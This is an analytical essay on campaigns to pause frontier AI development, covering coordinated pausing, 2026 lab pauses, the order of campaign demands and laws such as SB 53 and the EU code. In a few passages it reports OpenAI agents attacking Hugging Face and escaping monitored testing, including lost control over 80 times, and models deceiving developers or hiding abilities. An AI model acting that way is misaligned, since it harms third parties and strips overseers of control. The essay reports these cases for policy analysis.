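In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops some of its work and notifies other developers, which pause related work too. They resume once they have studied the danger and put safeguards in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a law. It combines the if-then trigger with the promise to stop together, so a company that finds a danger doesn't fall behind by admitting it.

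Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as a major obstacle to a joint pause. The law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products or development, because such agreements usually harm customers. A joint pause is such an agreement, whatever its motive. Even a chief executive who publicly offers to stop if rivals do may want legal advice before agreeing to one. A campaign could therefore ask companies to seek clearance from the authorities together. This asks less than a pause, and a company that refuses will be hard to believe if it says it is only waiting for coordination.

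#### Four ways to check a slowdown

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, which the group calls tentative and says it worked out in less than a week. The options are meant as government rules, but developers could write most of them into a mutual promise.

| Rule | What an auditor checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary full pause, for example by using all compute to serve customers | That no compute goes to anything else | Companies can stockpile training data beforehand, and people can still find ways to run models more efficiently |
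| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | The two shares, and whether the code and results are public | A "customer" could produce training data for the developer |
| AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Logs of what each model did | People will dispute what counts as AI research |
| A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Estimates by several assessors with employee-level access | Companies will press the assessors for low numbers |

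The full pause is probably the easiest to verify, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a project is safety or capability research. Publication eases this problem under the second rule, because a company gains less from capability research that its competitors can read. AI Futures thinks the risk ceiling would be best if assessors applied it well, but the ceiling relies most on opinion.

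OpenAI has instead proposed basing thresholds partly on a shared measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. It has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also relays the objection that outsiders can't verify figures that come from OpenAI's internal code.

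Stop the AI Race could make the promise it asks chief executives to sign much more useful by adding a few terms. It could list the developers whose halt would trigger the pause and ask each to name an acceptable auditor by a fixed date. The promise could also let every company resume if the auditor reports that one has restarted or hasn't opened its records within 30 days. A chief executive who would never pause could still sign, but would have to give an auditor access to prove that the condition had not been met.

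### The pauses of 2026

While their leaders discussed a conditional pause, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work alone.

On August 18, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. In *Path to Astra*, it added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. In September it went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. AP reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company has since said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

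Anthropic's measures came without an incident to explain them. On November 30 it announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

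| Pause | What stopped | What went on | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Other kinds of training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, six weeks | Pretraining of the next generation | Research, and sales of existing models | Anthropic, and perhaps METR's embedded staff |
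| Anthropic, release hold | General release of new frontier models | Internal use | The public can see releases, but not which models are waiting |
| Anthropic, 14 days | Use of a new model in capability research | Its use in safety, security and alignment research; use of older models | Anthropic, or an evaluator with usage logs |

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. This is mostly right, but the blog also provides the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had disclosed it to investors on October 26, in a prospectus where a false statement carries legal risk. Part of the November announcement had therefore already been disclosed. Anthropic had also kept selling and updating its products, and released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9.

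The company says the delay helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company is setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights. This is useful work for six weeks, though nobody outside the company has published a check on it either.

It is harder to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

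The 14-day rule is weaker than it may look. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. If the three unreleased models that METR found all advanced the frontier, Anthropic was finishing a new frontier model roughly every five or six weeks. At that pace, a 14-day wait would have kept its researchers one model behind about a third of the time, and a 60-day wait would have kept them behind continuously. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and says it may lengthen the wait.

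None of these pauses was conditional on what rivals did. That weakens the claim that a company can't stop alone, at least for a few weeks while it keeps serving customers. In the game's terms, a short pause alone may be worth well over 0. These pauses don't show that a company could stop alone for a year.

### The case against pausing

Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a six-week pause by all the American developers would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead, and a one-year pause could use up all of it. AI Futures replies that a slower American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less to steal. That might lengthen the lead, but nobody has measured by how much.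 Amodei's argument is strongest against a long pause that excludes China, and has little force against one that China joins.

A pause also delays whatever good the next models would do, for example in medicine, and the wait may harm people who would have benefited. How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a pause would reduce that chance. Informed people disagree widely about both.

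Critics of stopping now can also argue that it may be too early. AI Futures expects a month of delay to be worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. But a campaign that waits until then depends on companies to recognise when that point has come, and they may not. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.

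Formal requirements could favour the leading companies. Tech Trenches points out that a newly listed Anthropic can afford testing, embedded evaluators and long waits more easily than a smaller lab trying to catch up. Limiting a demand to the few most advanced developers would protect smaller ones until they became advanced enough to be covered.

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise to pause depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot observe. Campaigners could ask him to publish what evidence would change his mind, and to name someone outside the company who would say when that evidence had appeared.

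## Moving from cheap demands to costly ones

A campaign escalates its demands when it asks a company for more in each cycle than in the last. This differs from using harsher tactics to press the same demand. Michaël Trazzi used an extreme tactic for a demand that would have required little of the company when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025. He said he wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do so.

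### The case for starting cheap

A new group has no track record, so a company loses little by ignoring it. An early win gives the group some credibility and teaches its volunteers how to run a campaign. It can also create a norm, because once several companies have published a document, the others have to explain why they haven't.

Campaigners can also learn from a first concession what to ask for next, as AIWI did from OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy. AIWI had announced both levels of its demand at the start, so no company could later complain that AIWI had hidden the harder one.

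Trazzi chose his 2025 demand partly because he thought DeepMind could grant it. *'Stop AI Race'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that when a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause in January 2026, he answered "I think so". Although he said this only in an interview, the group could quote it to the other chief executives.

### The case against

A company that meets a campaign's first demand may go no further. Companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and two years later graders were still asking the highest-ranked companies for measurable thresholds. A company can also claim credit for the easy step and stop responding to the campaign. If the step was symbolic, it may also weaken support for a law.

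Campaigns may also be too slow for the pace of AI development. Six months into AIWI's campaign, only one more company had published its policy. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic may have been finishing a new frontier model every five or six weeks.

Whether a campaign should ask for a costly demand directly or work up to it depends on its odds at each step and how much time it has. As a rough example, suppose asking directly has a 5% chance of success, while working up to the demand takes three steps with chances of 80%, 50% and 25%, each assuming the campaign won the step before. With time for all three steps, the campaign would win the costly demand 10% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). If there is less than a 50% chance of having that much time, asking directly is more likely to win it.

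But a group could instead repeat the costly demand in all three cycles. If the attempts were independent, it would win at least once about 14% of the time, which is better than the odds of the gradual route. They probably aren't independent, since a company that has refused twice is likely to refuse again. These numbers are invented and leave out the value of the two smaller wins. The case for starting with cheap demands therefore depends on how much early wins improve the odds of later ones, and nobody has measured that for AI companies.

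### Opening with a large demand

A campaign can also start with the larger demand, asking for a one-year pause and then settling for a 30-day hold on releases. The smaller demand looks reasonable by comparison, and the company may feel that it has won a concession.

Making a large demand and then settling for a much smaller one works badly for a group that sincerely considers the large demand necessary. If PauseAI told its supporters that only a global halt would keep them safe and then accepted a month's delay, some would reasonably feel misled. The company may also conclude that the group's next demand is negotiable.

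### Experiments on the order of requests

Psychologists have studied both orders. They call small-then-large requests "foot-in-the-door" and large-then-small requests "door-in-the-face".

In the original foot-in-the-door study in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked people to let a team into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Yu-kai Chou, who writes about game design, reports that 52.8% of those who had first answered eight questions about soap agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who had not.

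Later results are much weaker. The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) found correlations of .17 for small-then-large requests and .15 for large-then-small ones, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed overall, a correlation of .17 would mean 58.5% agreeing after a small first request and 41.5% without one. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports repeats of the 1966 experiment in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

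The large-then-small effect has held up better in a direct replication. In 1975 Robert Cialdini's team asked students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. After they refused, the team asked them to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with about 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. For *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues approached 410 people on a campus in Cologne with the same requests. They found almost the same pattern, according to their account published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists. They attribute it to reciprocity, in which people who see the asker give way feel they should give way too.

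Compliance also depends on who makes the second request and when. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and from the same person or someone else. Starting with a small request increased compliance in every combination except when the same person immediately asked for more. In *To comply or not comply*, a field experiment, a different organisation made the second request. People who had refused a 50-question telephone survey were then less willing to answer 30 questions, the opposite of what a campaign that opens with a large demand would want.

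#### Do companies respond like individuals?

These experiments are a poor guide to how companies behave. The subjects were strangers asked for a few minutes or hours of their time, whereas a company may have to risk months of revenue. A company's lawyers, product managers and executives also discuss its answer to a demand, and they can see that another demand is coming.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identified six processes that could explain why people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. One is self-perception, in which people who agree to help come to see themselves as helpful. This has no obvious counterpart in a company whose legal department approved the first concession to end a dispute. Consistency and conformity apply more easily to companies, because executives dislike contradicting themselves in public and companies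 compare themselves with rivals.

Two findings from the 1984 meta-analysis also suggest caution. Making a large request and then a smaller one worked only when the delay between them was brief, but companies may take months to reply. The effect of a small first request depended on whether it came with an incentive, and Chou explains that paying people for the first step removes the effect. Campaigners often reward a first concession with public praise, which might also remove the effect if an executive agreed mainly to get the praise.

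Burger and Caputo (2015) examined "low-ball" requests, in which the asker makes the request more demanding after someone has agreed to it. They found that these requests worked best when the agreement was public and the increase was small. A campaign that openly did this to a company would lose the company's trust, but the finding mildly supports seeking public commitments and increasing demands in small steps.

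The two effects are small and almost the same size, so campaigners should choose the order of their demands mainly for other reasons, such as how much time they have and what they would learn from a first win.

### Radical flanks

A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme goals or tactics than the rest. It may make moderates look reasonable or discredit the whole movement.

Herbert Haines (1984) found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money between 1957 and 1970 as other parts of the movement grew more radical. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical flank also increases support for moderate groups, using two online experiments about animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 people. The flank's radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but a radical agenda did not.

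That result is discouraging for escalation because it suggests that a group can't make a conditional pause more popular merely by having someone else demand more. SFist mentions one group that does demand more, Stop AI, which wants to end the industry altogether. Extreme tactics can also backfire. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns against governments and found no benefit from armed groups fighting for change at the same time. Armed struggle was associated with lower public participation, which was associated with less success.

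None of these studies measured concessions by companies. An executive might prefer to negotiate with the moderates, or might treat the whole movement as a security problem.

### Stop the AI Race from March to November

Stop the AI Race's demands changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Demand | Addressed to | Turnout in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Say whether they would stop if every other major lab credibly did | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count |
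| July 11 | Commit to stopping if every other major company, and China, does | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work | Reports range from over 200 to about 400 |
| September 17 | Declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city | Mayor and supervisors | Dozens |
| November | Negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence | Presidents Trump and Xi | About 150 |

In March, the group's main aim was to convince chief executives. *'Stop the AI Race'* (exchange4media, 2026) quotes Trazzi's plan: "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause… we can enforce this."

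By July the group had a partial concession to respond to. In a passage that Sloan quotes, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had written that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Trazzi replied that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. His own posts had asked for statements in March and now asked for a commitment, though the March event page had already used the word "commit".

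The July march also put more emphasis on the public. Thirteen groups took part, and the organisers argued that public scrutiny could push companies to behave more responsibly, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The group was already calling for an international agreement that would include China and leave existing AI systems in use. Trazzi told the crowd that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop".

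The companies were making much the same argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that developers wanted government-backed rules that applied to every company at once. In September Trazzi said he was turning to the city because Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for government intervention and the federal government had not responded. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă* reported that the September marchers wanted a global treaty too.

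The November marchers made the treaty their main demand, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. Protesters rallied in about 20 cities, and around 100 people marched in Paris, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The head of the French group Pause IA said that "we cannot trust companies to guarantee our safety". One San Francisco protester told AFP, according to Enikos, that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if the United States alone did, China would.

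#### Escalation or a new target?

Asking chief executives for a firmer promise in July was a mild escalation. Naming China may even have made the promise easier to make, because a condition that includes China is less likely to be met.

Stop the AI Race's later changes were mainly changes of target. The institutions that could have ended the campaign by granting its demand were companies in July, a city in September and two governments in November. The treaty demand is far larger than the March one, but making it isn't the same as asking more of a company that has already agreed to something.

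The change still followed from what the group had learned. In response to its cheap demand, several executives had said that coordination was the obstacle, and governments are better placed to provide coordination. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* starts from that position. The change's weakness is that the companies never had to finish answering the earlier demand. A campaign could pursue the treaty and still ask each chief executive for a signed promise and the name of an acceptable auditor.

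Turnout in San Francisco gives no sign that the demands built on one another, though the November rallies were held in many more cities. Attendance also depends on the date, the weather and recent news.

### A three-step sequence

As an illustration, suppose a campaign wants xAI to hold back a model that fails an outside test. The campaign would announce all three steps on January 18, 2027.

| Step | What xAI has to do | Deadline | What triggers the next step |
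|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a testing policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for, the result that counts as a failure and who decides on release | March 1, 2027 | The policy is online and contains a definition of failure |
| 2 | Sign a contract with a named tester that can examine each new model for 30 days before release and publish its findings | June 1, 2027 | The tester confirms the contract and that it has started work |
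| 3 | Promise to hold a release for at least 30 days if the tester finds that the model failed, and until a repeat test shows that it passes | September 1, 2027 | The campaign starts monitoring releases |

The first step matters mostly because it produces the definition of failure that the third step needs. xAI would know this and might define failure so narrowly that no model could fail. To reduce this risk, the campaign could ask the tester to publish its opinion of the definition as part of the second step. The campaign should not start the third step until xAI has answered any serious criticism.

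If the campaign kept the later steps secret, xAI might write a better policy but could fairly accuse the group of bad faith in June. Announcing the later steps also makes it harder for xAI to present the policy as a settlement.

When a company misses a deadline, the campaign should not automatically move to its next demand. If xAI hasn't published a policy by March 1, the campaign could use stronger tactics for the same demand for 60 days. If that fails, it could take all its demands to xAI's customers or to legislators, because a company that won't publish a policy is unlikely to give a tester access.

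The third step would be a real constraint, but rivals could still release their own models in the meantime. *Coordinated Pausing* offers a possible fourth step, in which other developers pause related work too. PauseAI would ask for more from the start, since it wants no model deployed until independent testing shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities.

#### When to skip a step

A campaign should skip any step the company has already taken. OpenAI and Anthropic both give access to named testers, so a campaign against either could begin with the third step, as long as it defined what counts as failure.

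A campaign should also move to a larger demand early when an incident makes that demand winnable. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators, so a campaign still asking them to publish a testing policy would have been asking for much less than they were offering.

Finally, the sequence takes more than seven months, and it would not cover anything xAI released before September. If the company announced a much more powerful model for May, the campaign should immediately ask for a test and a hold on that one model, then return to the general policy.

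## Turning voluntary pledges into legal duties

Even a company that grants every step of a campaign's sequence can change its mind later. A legal duty is harder to drop, and a pledge can become one in five ways:

- A legislature copies the pledge into a statute.
- A statute makes companies follow whatever safety policy they publish.
- A regulator recognises a voluntary code, so that companies can meet their legal duties by following it.
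- A court applies consumer-protection law to a company's misleading statements about safety.
- The company makes the promise in a contract with someone who can enforce it.

| Law | Main duties | Who has to comply | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (some duties also apply to smaller developers) | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
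| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Developers of similar size | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (lighter duties apply to others) | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

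The operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training the model.

### What the state laws took from earlier promises

SB 53 made two voluntary promises binding on the largest developers: the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework and the White House promise to report on new models. By the time these developers deploy a model, they must also publish a description of the part outside evaluators played in their risk assessments. Google could defend its silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 because the Seoul text set no date, and SB 53 removes that defence. Under the law, giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company might therefore still try to avoid the requirement by calling a release "experimental", but it would struggle to argue that it gave hundreds of millions of free users access mainly for evaluation.

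SB 53 leaves out the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds. It doesn't require outside testing either, so a company can comply by reporting that no outsider took part. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In the keep-or-break model, SB 53 makes the consequences of a secret breach worse for a company but hardly changes the consequences of open withdrawal, so it would not stop a company from dropping a pause promise as Anthropic did.

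The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These rules cover much of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, but not the independent expert body they asked for. The law doesn't protect contractors or make companies publish the outcome figures that AIWI asks for.

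The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to the missing Seoul promise. The governor's later amendments removed this ban and brought the law into line with California's.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, whereas the Seoul signatories promised only to consider outside evaluators "as appropriate". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei listed SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency laws that Anthropic had supported. He argued that it was time to go beyond transparency and give the government power to block a dangerous model.

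Two California bills concern the people who check AI developers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to pay for certification, but they might look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. It wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor, so it would be most useful alongside a law like SB 315.

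### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act describes in general terms the duties of companies that develop the most powerful models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter turns the Seoul framework into a document with required contents. A signatory has to assess four named risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It also has to bring in outside evaluators, unless one of the code's exceptions applies. It promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the model's serious risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise that SB 53 leaves out. But the company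 sets its own risk tiers and decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

The European Commission has stronger powers than California's attorney general has under SB 53. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its fines could also be larger. Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equals about 12 minutes of that revenue, while a Commission fine of 3% of it would be about $1 billion. A company might fear the SB 53 fine much less than a public finding that it broke California's safety law.

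### The allegations that OpenAI broke SB 53

The Midas Project made the first public allegation in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The watchdog argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

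OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment.

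The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, OpenAI clarified the rule in the safety report for the model whose release depended on that rule. The Midas Project has a fair point that OpenAI should have settled the meaning first.

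Further allegations, made in September, depend less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. Under this framework, the company assesses each new model for four risks and assigns each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra included no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

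OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. It might also argue that it assigned the tiers internally. But anyone can check whether a system card is missing a tier, while the February dispute depends on an ability that OpenAI itself can't measure well.

There is no public ruling on any of these allegations. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so a watchdog can publish a strong case but must then wait for that office to act.

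### Lawsuits over misleading statements

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the July attack on Hugging Face. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

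California wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the Hugging Face hack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

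Campaign groups have sued under the same law themselves. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other plaintiffs sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX. They ask for court orders, not damages. Private plaintiffs normally have to show that the conduct cost them money or property, which may be difficult for an advocacy group.

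Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that no AI statute covers, such as those in a blog post about secure testing. But it works best on definite statements of fact, such as "we monitor every test," because vague statements like "we take safety seriously" are almost impossible to disprove.

### A promise in a contract

An agreement with a state can bind a company to a deadline. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

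That brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, concluded that the Foundation had met the agreement's minimum requirements but not its intent. The agreement delivered what it specified, so anyone who wanted a majority of independent directors needed to get that number into the text. A campaign usually can't sign such a contract itself, but it can press an attorney general, a large customer or a union to ask for the term.

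### The incentive to write vaguer policies

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own policy may encourage it to promise less. Suppose one company promises to test every model for 20 named abilities but tests for only 19. Another promises "appropriate" tests and tests for ten. Only the first has clearly broken its policy, although it tested for nearly twice as many abilities. Lawyers at both companies would probably recommend the vaguer wording next time.

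Some evidence suggests this incentive exists, but little shows companies acting on it. OpenAI's February defence relied on ambiguous wording, and the company has faced no known penalty for it. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it cited weak tests, inactive governments and the difficulty of acting alone. OpenAI retreated from its promise about "medium" risks in April 2025, before SB 53 was law. The timing of these changes therefore doesn't show that the law caused them.

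Companies seem to be separating their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Zvi claims that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its RSP, making one submission for the law and another "for real". A company can have good reasons for this, since a voluntary policy can include ambitious goals that the company isn't sure of meeting. But staff may then make release decisions under a document that the state can't enforce.

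OpenAI's legal document is also more specific than its voluntary Preparedness Framework because it covers loss of control, which the framework omits. The legal document covers the same four risks as the EU code, which probably explains why loss of control appears in a document that California may be able to enforce. If so, requiring specific contents made a company's policy more precise, and The Midas Project could then check it.

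SB 53 already lists subjects that a framework has to address, such as thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. It leaves the substance to the company, which can address thresholds without setting a measurable one. A legislature could reduce the advantage of vagueness by requiring every framework to include:

- an assessment of each of a fixed list of risks, with the result published at release;
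- a measurable threshold for each risk, and the test that shows whether a model has crossed it;
- the action the company will take at that threshold, and the executive responsible;
- a statement that staff use this same document when they decide on a release;
- a way to get a regulator's ruling on unclear wording before the release.

Legislators may write bad tests into law. Amodei preferred transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 for a similar reason. He feared that early rules would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the real risks. A statute could set the list of risks and let a regulator update the tests, but companies could pressure the regulator to weaken them.

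### Two proposals on one day

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published proposals for controlling the most advanced AI. Amodei wanted a law based on five principles. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the principles alongside Anthropic's own measures.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic already does |
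|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess models that a company trains or uses internally as well as those it releases | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or a licensed outsider | Uses testers under voluntary agreements |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Admits METR's staff |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors | Plans to try 14 days |
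| Pacing | Accept that the government may block training or deployment if abilities pass a limit without matching progress on safety | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

His June proposal focused on the power to block deployment. The November version also covers training and internal use, where much of the danger may arise before the public sees a model. It would keep existing liability, so a company that followed the new rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

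The outline doesn't yet draft the hardest provisions. Zvi supports requiring an audited risk assessment, but doubts that anyone can specify one that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't game. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". A waiting period delays the use of each new model but doesn't limit how much more capable it can be than the last one.

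OpenAI proposed two principles for standards that AI developers would share. The first is to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, with limits that can change over time. The second is to require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

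The main difference is that Amodei relies on law, while OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies and, as Diario TI points out, gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's proposal also specifies no verifier or penalty, so a standard on those terms would have the same weaknesses as the Seoul commitments. Altman had separately called for federal regulation in September.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Responding to Amodei's essay, Casar wrote that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

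A ban would bind every American developer at once, regardless of how each company judges its own safeguards. Someone would still have to decide when a system surpasses human abilities, which is at least as hard as deciding whether Anthropic has doubled the pace of AI progress. The temporary pause is easier to define, but it would last indefinitely if Congress couldn't agree on rules. Supporters of the ban may welcome that, but Amodei would object that it gives authoritarian states time to catch up.

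### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until March 2026, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

Sacks argues that established companies can afford testing and approval while start-ups can't. In August 2026 he predicted that models would wait in a queue for approval and that China would win as a result. In October he attacked the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable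 for true frontier companies but expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

A fixed compute threshold does reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but that is a reason to choose a better threshold, such as SB 53's revenue test, not a reason to oppose regulating the largest developers. Whatever Anthropic's motives, critics have to show that the rule itself is bad, because a rule can reduce danger even if the company that proposed it expects to benefit.

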